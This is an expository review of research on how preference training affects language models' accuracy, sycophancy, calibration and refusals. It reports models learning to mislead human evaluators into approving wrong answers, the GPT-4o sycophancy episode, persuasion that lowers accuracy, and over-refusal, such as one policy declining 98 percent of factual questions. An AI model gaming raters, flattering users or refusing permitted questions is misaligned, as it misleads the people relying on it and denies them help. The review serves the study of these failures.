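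The comparisons themselves also show some dislike of false statements. In *DecipherPref*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 mark features such as fluency and unsupported facts in 5,000 pairs of summaries from this dataset, and computed others, such as length, directly. They then ranked the features with a Bradley-Terry model, counting a feature as winning when its summary won. Hallucinated facts came near the bottom, along with excessive brevity and material off the main point. The method makes the strong assumption that every feature of the winning summary beat every feature of the losing one, so a harmless feature can rank low because it often appears beside a bad one. Even so, hallucinations probably wouldn't rank that low if labelers ignored them.

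A third possibility is that people and automatic metrics measure accuracy differently. OpenAI's labelers scored each summary for accuracy, coverage and overall quality, so a halo effect may have raised their accuracy scores. Automatic metrics avoid this problem but have others.

*Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback* (Roit, Ferret et al., 2023) provides a partial test by reporting automatic checks on summaries that OpenAI released from its RLHF model. An entailment classifier, which checks whether a source supports a text, accepted 94.6 percent of these summaries and 94.1 percent of those from a supervised T5 model with 11 billion parameters. Scores were also similar on a second measure, which compares answers to questions about the summary and its source, at 74.2 for the RLHF model and 74.3 for T5. The RLHF summaries were a third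 longer, averaging 37 tokens against 28, which gave them more room for factual errors.

This comparison isn't ideal, since T5 was Google's model rather than OpenAI's supervised baseline. Roit and colleagues also didn't use AlignScore. But if the labelers had overlooked a large loss of accuracy in OpenAI's summaries, these checks should probably have detected some of it.

The most likely explanation is therefore the models and the details of their training. The public GPT-J model was a separate attempt at the same recipe and was close in size to OpenAI's larger model, so size alone can't be the reason. It may have had a worse reward model or gone further past the point where more reward still meant better summaries. DPO's small loss is consistent with this, but the DPO model may also just have changed less. Its ROUGE-L score with beam search was 27.2, close to the supervised model's 26.7,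 while the RLHF model's was 23.6.

Measuring accuracy at several stages of training, with the same people and metrics, would settle much of this. For now, the evidence supports only the conclusion that training on overall preferences for summaries can lower accuracy but doesn't have to, even with nearly the same data.

### Accuracy at the expense of detail

Training for accuracy can cause the opposite loss, as it did with image captions. Roit and colleagues trained T5 on XSum, a collection of BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. Each reference summary is the article's opening sentence, and the model sees only the rest of the article. The reference therefore often contains facts that the model can't find, which encourages it to invent facts. When people checked 100 of these references, they judged only 24 percent to be fully supported.

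The reward was the logarithm of the probability that the entailment classifier assigned to "supported", combined with a KL penalty:

$$r=(1-\alpha)\,\log P(\text{supported}\mid x,y)+\alpha\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}$$

Roit and colleagues trained one policy with a weak penalty (α = 0.1) and another with a stronger one (α = 0.2). The second policy also sampled its words less randomly. Three people then answered yes-or-no questions about each of 100 summaries per model. The questions covered whether the summary was supported by the article, included the important information (salience) and was concise.

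| Training | Supported, by classifier | Supported, by people | Salient | Concise | ROUGE-1 | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 64% | 27% | 62% | 35% | 45.3 | 21.7 |
| Stronger penalty | 83% | 39% | 71% | 45% | 44.8 | 20.1 |
| Weak penalty | 95% | 57% | 78% | 61% | 41.8 | 17.7 |

Human raters were much stricter than the classifier, but the weak penalty improved both sets of scores by about 30 percentage points. Salience and conciseness also rose, and raters found nearly all the summaries comprehensible, so the model lost nothing by the human ratings. ROUGE fell, however, and a developer who tracked only that metric might have rejected the best model.

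The summaries lost detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which a summary changed status during training with the stronger penalty, mostly from unsupported to supported. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail such as a place, a time or a reason. In one case, it first wrote that two people had been arrested on suspicion of manslaughter after a boy died at a water park, and later left out what they were suspected of. In another 13 cases, the model had replaced a specific detail with a vaguer one, such as changing "landed in Florida" to "returned to Earth" in a summary about astronauts.

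The vaguer sentence is better if Florida wasn't in the article. But if the article gave the reason for the arrests, the reader has lost something useful, and a rater would lower the salience score only if they considered the reason important. None of the questions measured how much true information the summaries had lost.

During training with the stronger penalty, the smallest model, with 220 million parameters, ended up writing summaries half as long as the references, while the classifier accepted a growing share of them. The average length changed only slightly for the 770-million-parameter model and the 11-billion-parameter T5. On Reddit posts, the classifier already accepted 94 percent of the supervised model's summaries. The largest model reached 99 percent, and its summaries became only about one token shorter.

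Ye and colleagues had each model write two very similar summaries of a document and scored both with two lightweight accuracy metrics. If both metrics scored the same summary higher, the researchers added the pair to the DPO training data. AlignScore rose for every model on both Reddit posts and BBC articles. They also had GPT-4o-mini choose between summaries of 500 documents from each dataset. The table shows the Reddit results, where "DeepSeek" is a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1.

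| Model | Change in AlignScore | Preferred to the starting model's | Preferred to the RLHF model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | +9.3 | 47.2% | 40.4% |
| GPT-J | +4.2 | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| LLaMA 3.2 | +2.1 | 43.4% | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek | +1.8 | 40.8% | Not tested |

The judge usually preferred the less accurate models, citing their greater detail. But its instructions were to decide which summary better covered the most important points, and to go by faithfulness only if neither summary was good. A judge that followed them would often choose a fuller summary with a mistake over a less complete but accurate one.

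The models that gained the most accuracy lost the least preference, both in the table and on BBC articles. This suggests that the accuracy gains don't simply explain the preference losses. On BBC articles, BART gained 24.7 points of AlignScore and still won 51.4 percent of comparisons with its starting model, which is about even. DeepSeek gained 0.7 points and won only 39.0 percent. Perhaps the newer models had few errors left to remove, so training mostly removed true details.

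Choi and colleagues found a case where accuracy and preference rose together. They trained GPT-J to prefer its own beam-search summaries to ones it sampled at random, without human comparisons. With beam search, AlignScore rose from 89.2 to 91.6, and GPT-3.5 preferred the new summaries to the supervised model's 59 percent of the time. With greedy decoding, AlignScore rose from 83.5 to 86.8, and GPT-3.5 preferred the new summaries 51 percent of the time.

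## Do dialogue models become more accurate as people rate them higher?

Dialogue models do not reliably become more accurate as people rate them higher. In 2022, people preferred an early assistant trained with RLHF to its supervised baseline overall, and it did better on a test of common misconceptions, but it invented facts about twice as often when working from a given text. In a later experiment, RLHF led people to approve more wrong answers, while the share of correct answers hardly changed. Other comparisons found that accuracy improved, though in some the answers also became less concise.

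### InstructGPT

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, to follow instructions and called the result InstructGPT. They followed the RLHF recipe that Stiennon and colleagues had used for summaries, using demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and labelers' rankings of four to nine outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts.

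Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to those of the equally large GPT-3 in 85 percent of comparisons, and to those of the largest supervised baseline in 73 percent. They also answered yes-or-no questions about each output, including whether it made up facts in a "closed-domain" task, such as summarizing a text, where the output should only use information from the prompt. The figures below, from OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), combine models of three sizes.

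| Measure | GPT-3 | Supervised baseline | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with invented facts (closed-domain tasks) | 41.4% | 7.8% | 17.2% |
| Score on TruthfulQA | 22.4% | 20.6% | 41.3% |
| Outputs appropriate for a customer assistant | 81.1% | 88.0% | 90.2% |

OpenAI's announcement correctly reports that InstructGPT makes up facts less often than GPT-3. But training GPT-3 to imitate human demonstrations had already cut the rate to 7.8 percent, and RLHF then raised it to 17.2 percent, undoing 28 percent of the improvement. The paper gives InstructGPT's rate as 21 percent, which would mean RLHF undid 39 percent.

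The results were the opposite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that can lead models to repeat common misconceptions. Imitation didn't help, but RLHF doubled the score. A developer who ran only one of these two tests would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the kind of accuracy the other one measures. However, the smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse on TruthfulQA than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

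The increase in invented facts has several possible causes. Summarization and closed question answering made up only about 7 percent of the prompts used to train the reward model, so it had few chances to learn how much invention matters in those tasks. The labelers also put helpfulness to the user first during training, whereas Ouyang and colleagues asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The labelers still preferred InstructGPT, perhaps because most prompts asked for something else, such as a story or a list of ideas. Finally, InstructGPT may have written longer outputs, which tend to contain invented facts more often, just as longer captions tend to contain invented objects more often.

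RLHF also lowered scores on several public tests, including SQuAD and DROP, which measure reading comprehension. Ouyang and colleagues call such a loss an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they added a term to the training objective that rewards the policy for still predicting ordinary text from GPT-3's original training data:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log\pi(x)\big]$$

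The weight γ sets how much the term counts. In tuning experiments, a suitable γ reversed the declines on SQuAD and DROP and hardly lowered the reward, although the final model still scored below GPT-3 on both. Raising the KL penalty lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored either score. This supports the earlier point that the penalty doesn't protect any particular quality.

Labelers' preferences hardly changed when Ouyang and colleagues added the new term, so the overall rating reflected neither the loss in reading comprehension nor its partial recovery.

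InstructGPT also tended to accept false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it listed several theories and attributed some of them to unnamed experts, though it added that no hard scientific evidence supported them. GPT-3's answer was also nonsense. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too few questions with false premises for the model to learn to challenge them.

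In *FLAME* (2024), Lin, Gao and colleagues also found, more generally, that the usual sequence of imitation and reinforcement learning failed to make models more accurate and often led them to state more falsehoods. They trace part of the problem to imitation, because training a model on facts it doesn't already know can encourage it to invent others. Imitation removed most inventions in InstructGPT, but this was on closed-domain tasks, where the facts are in the prompt and a model can learn to stick to them without new knowledge. A supervised model may therefore be a strong baseline for accuracy in summarizing a document but a weak one in answering questions from memory.

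### More approval, but not more correct answers

An overall preference mixes accuracy with everything else labelers like. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people only whether each output was correct, then compared their judgments with known answers.

The researchers used two tasks. In the first, a model answered a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. Three to five people, working without a time limit, had established the correct option. In the second, the model wrote a program, which counted as correct only if it passed every test. Problems had an average of 34 tests each.

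Both models had 7 billion parameters and came from 2023. A Llama 2 model learned the reading task and a DeepSeek model learned programming, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning. Wen and colleagues tried three rewards:

- For reading, a reward model trained on people's judgments of answers and arguments for this same task.
- Also for reading, a general reward model trained on about 39,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the website now called LMArena.
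- For programming, a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests.

The programming rule stood in for human ratings because there were too few to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own. The rule predicted their verdicts better than true correctness did, with a correlation of 0.59 compared with 0.49. The correlation between one person's verdicts and another's was only slightly higher, at 0.63.

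Wen and colleagues then hired 35 people to judge the reading answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the programs. For 250 questions, each group judged outputs from the models before and after RLHF, without knowing which model had produced them. Judges had three minutes per reading answer and ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. The students could also run the programs on their own tests.

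| Task and reward | Change in approval (points) | Wrong verdicts | Wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, while the share of correct outputs barely increased. The last column includes only questions that both versions got wrong, so differences in which questions each could answer don't affect the comparison.

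The first two columns also show where the additional approval went. Approval consists of correct and wrong outputs that people accepted. Wrong verdicts consist of wrong outputs that people accepted and correct ones that they didn't. If the share of correct outputs stays the same, the change in wrong outputs accepted, as a share of all outputs, is

$$\Delta_{\text{wrong accepted}}=\tfrac12\big(\Delta_{\text{approval}}+\Delta_{\text{wrong verdicts}}\big)$$

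By this calculation, accepted wrong outputs rose by 10.8 points with the task-specific reading reward, 8.4 with the general one and about 14.4 in programming. Accepted correct outputs changed by −4.8, +1.0 and roughly 0 points, respectively. Nearly all the additional approval therefore went to wrong outputs, and a developer who saw only the approval rate would have mistaken it for progress.

Between 71 and 90 percent of the evaluators made more mistakes after RLHF, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people can't explain the result. The evaluators also didn't put in less effort. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes for both models, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds, compared with 540).

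Reinforcement learning does not always produce this result. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models on true correctness and had people judge outputs for 160 of the same questions. The share of correct outputs rose, while approval rose only slightly or even fell, and people's acceptance of wrong outputs increased much less than in the main experiment. Reading the outputs showed that the models still gave weak arguments, because the reward depended only on the chosen option. Evaluators often said they were unsure, which counted as not approving, so the more accurate model could look worse. The control also shows that these models could have become more accurate, but optimizing for likely approval had not achieved this.

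These results come from small models and hurried evaluators. Few people can read a 5,000-token passage in three minutes, so evaluators on the reading task had to rely heavily on the model's argument. People with more time or skill might approve fewer wrong outputs. The study also covers only two tasks, and its programming reward was based on fewer checks than a careful rater would make.

It is also unclear whether the models could see the passage in the reading task. The paper's list of training inputs includes the question and answer options but not the passage. If the reward model couldn't see the passage, it could hardly tell a true argument from a merely plausible one, and the result would be weaker evidence about reward models that can check a source. But some of the published answers refer closely to the passage, so the list may be incomplete.

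Hosking and colleagues found that raters miss more errors in assertive texts, but they had little evidence that models learn to exploit this during training. Wen and colleagues provide evidence that models learn to exploit raters' failure to catch errors in general, but they did not measure assertiveness.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. An update that it finished rolling out on April 25, 2025, made the model noticeably more sycophantic. This sycophancy went beyond agreeing with false beliefs. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

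The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI was already combining rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also believes that user ratings sometimes favor more agreeable answers.

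The covariance rule explains how changes that look harmless individually can be harmful together. As an example with invented numbers, suppose sycophancy has a covariance of −0.3 with the old reward, so training reduces sycophancy. If each of three changes to the training raises that covariance by 0.12, any one or two of them leave it negative, but all three raise it to +0.06, and training then makes the model more sycophantic. OpenAI describes its own explanation as an early assessment and published no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

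Most of the tests before the launch looked good. OpenAI's offline evaluations cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and those that tested behavior generally gave good results. In an A/B test, which compares the reactions of a small group using the new model with those of people using the old one, users seemed to like the update. But OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers and how much people use the model. The new reward was also based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so the A/B test was a poor check on whether that reward was training the model to behave badly.

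None of the evaluations OpenAI used to make launch decisions measured sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work wasn't part of the launch process. OpenAI used its evaluations of hallucination and deception more to track overall progress than to block launches. Some expert testers said the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users. It later called this "the wrong call".

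By Sunday, two days after the rollout ended, OpenAI had decided the model's behavior wasn't acceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. A thumbs-up records only a user's first reaction, so it misses cases where they like an agreeable answer at first but later regret the advice.

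OpenAI's account gives no figures for sycophancy or accuracy before and after the update, so readers can't tell from it how large the change was. But the account does show that a developer with many separate evaluations can miss a decline in a quality that none of them measures. OpenAI said it would add sycophancy to its launch evaluations and let concerns about behavior block a release even when A/B tests look good.

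### Models trained to persuade

The models that Wen and colleagues studied became more convincing without anyone intending it. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) studied models that developers or researchers had deliberately made more persuasive. In three experiments with 76,977 participants, 19 models argued about 707 political issues. The researchers then checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims the models had made.

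Additional training increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and instructions on how to persuade increased it by up to 27 percent. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also systematically lowered factual accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the persuasive effect to the models' ability to find information quickly and use it strategically.

The 51 percent figure is the largest gain from any kind of additional training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of a reward. Since instructions had a similar effect, the conflict between persuasion and accuracy doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. These models were also meant to persuade, whereas most developers ask raters to choose the better answer. The result applies to ordinary RLHF only to the extent that raters choose the answer that convinces them.

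### Gains in accuracy and losses in conciseness

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of training on preferences, all starting from the same supervised model. The model was LLaMA-7B, released in 2023, and the preference data combined about 9,700 instruction-following examples with about 10,800 safety examples.

Besides DPO and best-of-16 sampling, the researchers tested KTO, which learns from single outputs marked good or bad, and ORPO, which adds a preference term to ordinary imitation. A larger Llama model judged each answer against a reference answer. The table shows how often it rated the tested model's answer at least as good for accuracy and for conciseness. "Familiar" prompts resemble the training data, and "harder" prompts require several things in sequence.

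| Training | Accuracy, familiar | Accuracy, harder | Conciseness, familiar | Conciseness, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 76.1% | 75.8% | 66.3% | 56.5% |
| Best-of-16 | 78.7% | 79.5% | 60.1% | 47.1% |
| DPO | 77.9% | 82.7% | 49.0% | 31.1% |
| KTO | 78.3% | 83.9% | 43.0% | 44.0% |
| ORPO | 80.3% | 77.1% | 65.0% | 57.4% |

All four methods scored higher than imitation on accuracy. The tests used about 1,000 familiar prompts and 533 harder ones, so differences of two or three points could be chance. The gains of 7 and 8 points for DPO and KTO on the harder prompts are probably real, but both methods made answers much less concise. ORPO gained about four points of accuracy on familiar prompts with almost no loss of conciseness, so more accurate answers don't always have to be longer. It gained little on the harder prompts.

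The accuracy score may partly reward length. Janiak and colleagues define factuality for these prompts as both accuracy and completeness, so a longer answer can score higher by including more of what the user asked for. For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured accuracy more directly, using a separate classifier to check for unsupported claims. When the models chose their words with little randomness, the classifier accepted 83.0 percent of the supervised model's summaries and between 82.0 and 82.9 percent of those from the four methods in the table. By this measure, training on preferences left accuracy about the same.

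When words were chosen with more randomness, the supervised model's accuracy fell to 75.8 percent, while the other four models scored between 80.5 and 88.3 percent. Training on preferences may make unlikely and mistaken wordings rarer, which matters more when a model often picks unlikely words. Best-of-16 had the highest accuracy in this setting, but only 12 percent of its summaries were at least as concise as the reference, compared with 53 percent for the supervised model.

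The conciseness scores are less certain than the accuracy scores. The judge agreed with human annotators on 78 percent of accuracy verdicts but only 63 percent of conciseness verdicts, where guessing would often get about half right. This noise makes small differences unreliable, but it is unlikely to explain DPO's 17-point fall on familiar prompts.

The study leaves it unclear how accuracy and conciseness changed under PPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that Ouyang and colleagues and Wen and colleagues both used. Janiak and colleagues conclude that PPO kept answers fairly concise, but their appendix contains two conflicting sets of results for the same setting. In one, 64 percent of PPO's answers to familiar prompts are at least as concise as the reference, and its accuracy on harder prompts is 74.5 percent, slightly below the supervised model's. In the other, conciseness is 31 percent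 and accuracy is 84.2 percent. The first set suggests that PPO changed little in either quality, while the second suggests that it had a more extreme version of DPO's effect, with a large gain in accuracy and the worst loss of conciseness in the study.

Safety improved more clearly. On one set of harmful requests, the supervised model gave a harmful answer 91 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for ORPO, 37 percent for KTO and 3 percent for DPO. But the supervised model had never trained on the safety examples, so much of this gain probably comes from the new data rather than the methods. The study also doesn't report which models people would have preferred overall, so it shows that accuracy can rise after training on preferences, but not whether people would have given the highest ratings to the models that gained most in accuracy.

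## What happens to caution?

Training on a single score has often made models overconfident and less willing to say they don't know. Rewarding harmlessness has caused the opposite problem, needless refusals. Researchers measure three parts of caution separately: calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), abstaining when the model doesn't know the answer, and declining unsafe requests without refusing harmless ones.

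A model can be well calibrated and still give wrong answers. If it knows nothing about someone's birthday and gives every date a probability of 1/365, it is perfectly calibrated. But if it then picks a date at random, it will almost always be wrong, and it can prevent that error only by abstaining.

### Measuring calibration

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort $N$ answers into $M$ groups by confidence, often ten, and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

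$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$. Suppose a model gives 50 answers with 90 percent confidence, of which 35 are right, and 50 with 60 percent confidence, of which 30 are right. The first group's accuracy is 70 percent, so the gap between its confidence and accuracy is 0.2. The second group's accuracy is 60 percent, so it has no gap. The ECE is 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.1.

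Confidence can be uninformative even when the ECE is low. The same model could assign 65 percent confidence to all 100 answers and get a perfect ECE of zero, but users couldn't tell the correct answers from the wrong ones. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a random correct answer has a higher confidence than a random wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance.

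ECE also depends on accuracy. If a model always reports 100% confidence, its ECE equals its error rate, so ECE falls whenever the model gets more questions right, even though the model is no more cautious.

### Confidence before and after RLHF

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes an early comparison of a model's calibration before and after post-training. After pretraining (learning to predict text), the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A to D on multiple-choice exam questions closely matched its accuracy. Post-training, which included RLHF, made the match much worse, raising ECE from 0.007 to 0.074. The report doesn't separate the effect of RLHF from that of the other post-training steps.

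*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) examines the training steps separately for Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023. The original model and a version trained to imitate example answers were both better calibrated than a version that also went through DPO.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains why pretraining tends to produce good calibration. The pretraining loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. A systematically overconfident model could reduce this loss just by scaling some of its probabilities down, so training tends to remove the overconfidence.

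A reward for good answers has no such effect. Suppose option A is right 60 percent of the time and option B is right the other 40 percent, and the model starts by giving them those probabilities. If A earns 0.2 more reward on average and the KL penalty has a weight β of 0.05, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by $e^4$, or about 55. The model then picks A 99 percent of the time. Its accuracy rises from 52 to 60 percent because it rarely picks B, but its probability for A is now 39 percentage points too high.

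Models can also state their confidence in words or numbers. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested whether such statements affect reward models' ratings. They added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of each answer and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently rated the confident copy higher, even when people had rejected the answer. This isolates the effect of confidence better than the studies of raters' preference for assertive text, in which the content also changed.

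Leng and colleagues write that RLHF worsened calibration in their own training runs, but their results are mixed. For Llama3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of 12 comparisons with the supervised baseline, and accuracy rose in all nine. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE. On that assumption, average confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but accuracy usually rose by more. For Mistral-7B, ECE rose slightly in most comparisons.

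The researchers tried two remedies. One retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on answers people chose and low confidence on answers they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)\,(s-0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the reward for the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of past rewards, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. Claiming full confidence adds a point to an answer that is one point better than average and subtracts a point from one that is one point worse. The table shows Llama3-8B's results on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when it answered without reasoning first.

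| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 71.8% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| RLHF | 76.4% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| RLHF, retrained reward model | 77.1% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| RLHF, adjusted reward | 77.0% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

Both remedies reduced ECE without lowering accuracy. But AUROC didn't improve, so here the models mostly learned to express less confidence overall, not to recognize which answers were wrong. Both methods tie confidence to human preferences or the reward model's scores without checking whether the answer is true.

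### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Pretraining naturally produces some of these errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for facts with no pattern to learn, a calibrated model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of facts that appear only once in its training data. If 20 percent of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent wrong. But this applies to models fresh from pretraining. Later training could teach a model to abstain, and they argue that it often doesn't because of how developers score models.

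Most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know." A guess therefore never lowers the score, and one with a 20 percent chance of being right adds 0.2 points on average. Suppose two models can each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20 percent chance of guessing each of the others. If the first abstains on those 40 questions, it scores 60. If the second guesses, it scores 68 on average and ranks higher, even though it gives about 32 wrong answers.

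A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a wrong answer costs $c$ points and the model's chance of being right is $p$, answering earns $p-(1-p)c$ on average. Abstaining is better when

$$c>\frac{p}{1-p}$$

If a guess has a 20 percent chance of being right, any penalty above 0.25 points for a wrong answer makes guessing score worse on average than abstaining. With a penalty of 1 point, the guessing model in the example drops to 36 points and the abstaining one stays at 60.

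Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in each question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above the threshold. Thresholds of 50, 75 and 90 percent require penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points (the paper misprints the second as 2). Without a stated threshold, a model can't adjust its caution to the penalty, and a model that suits a mild penalty would do badly under a harsh one.

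They want this change in the main benchmarks, which developers care about most, and not just in special tests for hallucination. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its grading instructions suggest that admitting ignorance may score lower than a fair answer containing some invented facts. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) makes the same argument and extends it to reward models and AI judges that favor confident detail.

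The argument shows that an incentive exists but not how large it is, because Kalai and colleagues didn't train models under different scoring rules. A penalty also works only if the model can estimate its chances of being right. At a 75 percent threshold, a model that believes it is 90 percent likely to be right will answer. If it is right only half the time, it loses an average of one point per question.

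### Questions without an answer

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Shi, Zhao and Song, 2025) provides experimental evidence about this incentive. The researchers trained four open models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. They then tested the models on questions that have no answer, each with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know.

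In one example, the solver has to find which number was erased from a list of consecutive whole numbers starting from 1, given that the average of the rest is 35 7/17. The researchers removed the condition that the numbers start from 1, which leaves too little information to solve the problem. A model trained in the standard way assumed that there were 18 numbers and confidently answered 37.

All four models refused unanswerable questions less often after this training. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems fell from 30 percent to 8 percent. All the training problems had answers, so the training never rewarded "I don't know."

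Shi and colleagues then replaced 10 percent of the training problems with unanswerable ones and gave a reward of 1 for refusing those. The table compares standard training with training on this mixture.

| Model | Refused unanswerable word problems | Refused unanswerable factual questions | Accuracy, school mathematics | Accuracy, competition problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 94% | 90% → 88% | 55% → 47% |
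| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 9% → 99% | 90% → 85% | 57% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 16% → 35% | 80% → 80% | 57% → 47% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0% → 79% | 1% → 70% | 83% → 79% | 15% → 12% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse, even on factual questions, which the training did not include. The mathematics competition test has only 40 problems, so the losses of 3 to 10 points on it are uncertain. Accuracy on three other mathematics tests changed by 4 points or less.

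The reward itself should cause some loss of accuracy. On an answerable problem, "I don't know" earns 0, the same as a wrong answer. If a share $u$ of problems are unanswerable and a model can't tell which, refusing earns $u$ on average and attempting an answer earns $(1-u)p$, where $p$ is the chance of solving the problem if it is answerable. Refusing is better when $p<u/(1-u)$. This threshold is 11 percent when 10 percent of problems are unanswerable, and 43 percent when 30 percent are. When half are unanswerable, the model should refuse every problem it isn't certain it could solve. Real models can partly tell the two kinds of problem apart, but accuracy did fall as the unanswerable share grew. With half the problems unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy was about 45 percent, compared with about 55 percent under standard training.

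The labels also added some noise. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable problems, and a manual check found that about 87 percent of its attempts were correct. Training therefore sometimes rewarded refusal when an answer existed.

The near-perfect refusal rates on factual questions are hard to interpret because all 1,032 questions were unanswerable, so a model that refused everything would score 100 percent. Shi and colleagues tested answerable questions only in mathematics, and their results don't show how many answerable factual questions the new models would refuse. The models could well refuse too many, as a Llama policy did in an experiment by Wang and colleagues when it stopped answering 98 percent of factual questions.

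### Rewarding accurate confidence

A reward can also pay for honest confidence directly. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models give both an answer and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $a=1$ for a correct answer and $a=0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

$$r=a-(q-a)^2$$

The squared term is the Brier score, long used to grade weather forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, so a forecaster gets the best average score by reporting the true probability. For an answer with a 20 percent chance of being right, claiming certainty scores −0.6 on average, while stating 20 percent scores 0.04. A model that states the true probability $p$ scores $p^2$ on average, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

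Not every scoring rule has this second property. If the logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, an honest 20 percent guess earns about −0.3, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, so the model would do better by being wrong on purpose. Training on calibration alone has the same problem. Damani and colleagues prove that the reward works with any proper scoring rule whose penalties are suitably limited.

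Qwen2.5-7B was trained on questions about sets of paragraphs and, separately, on mathematics. Some of these sets lacked the information needed to answer the question. The "Other tasks" scores are averages over tests from outside the training data.

| Training data and reward | Accuracy | ECE | Accuracy, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paragraphs: none (original model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
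| Paragraphs: correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Paragraphs: correctness and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Mathematics: none (original model) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Mathematics: correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Mathematics: correctness and Brier score | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

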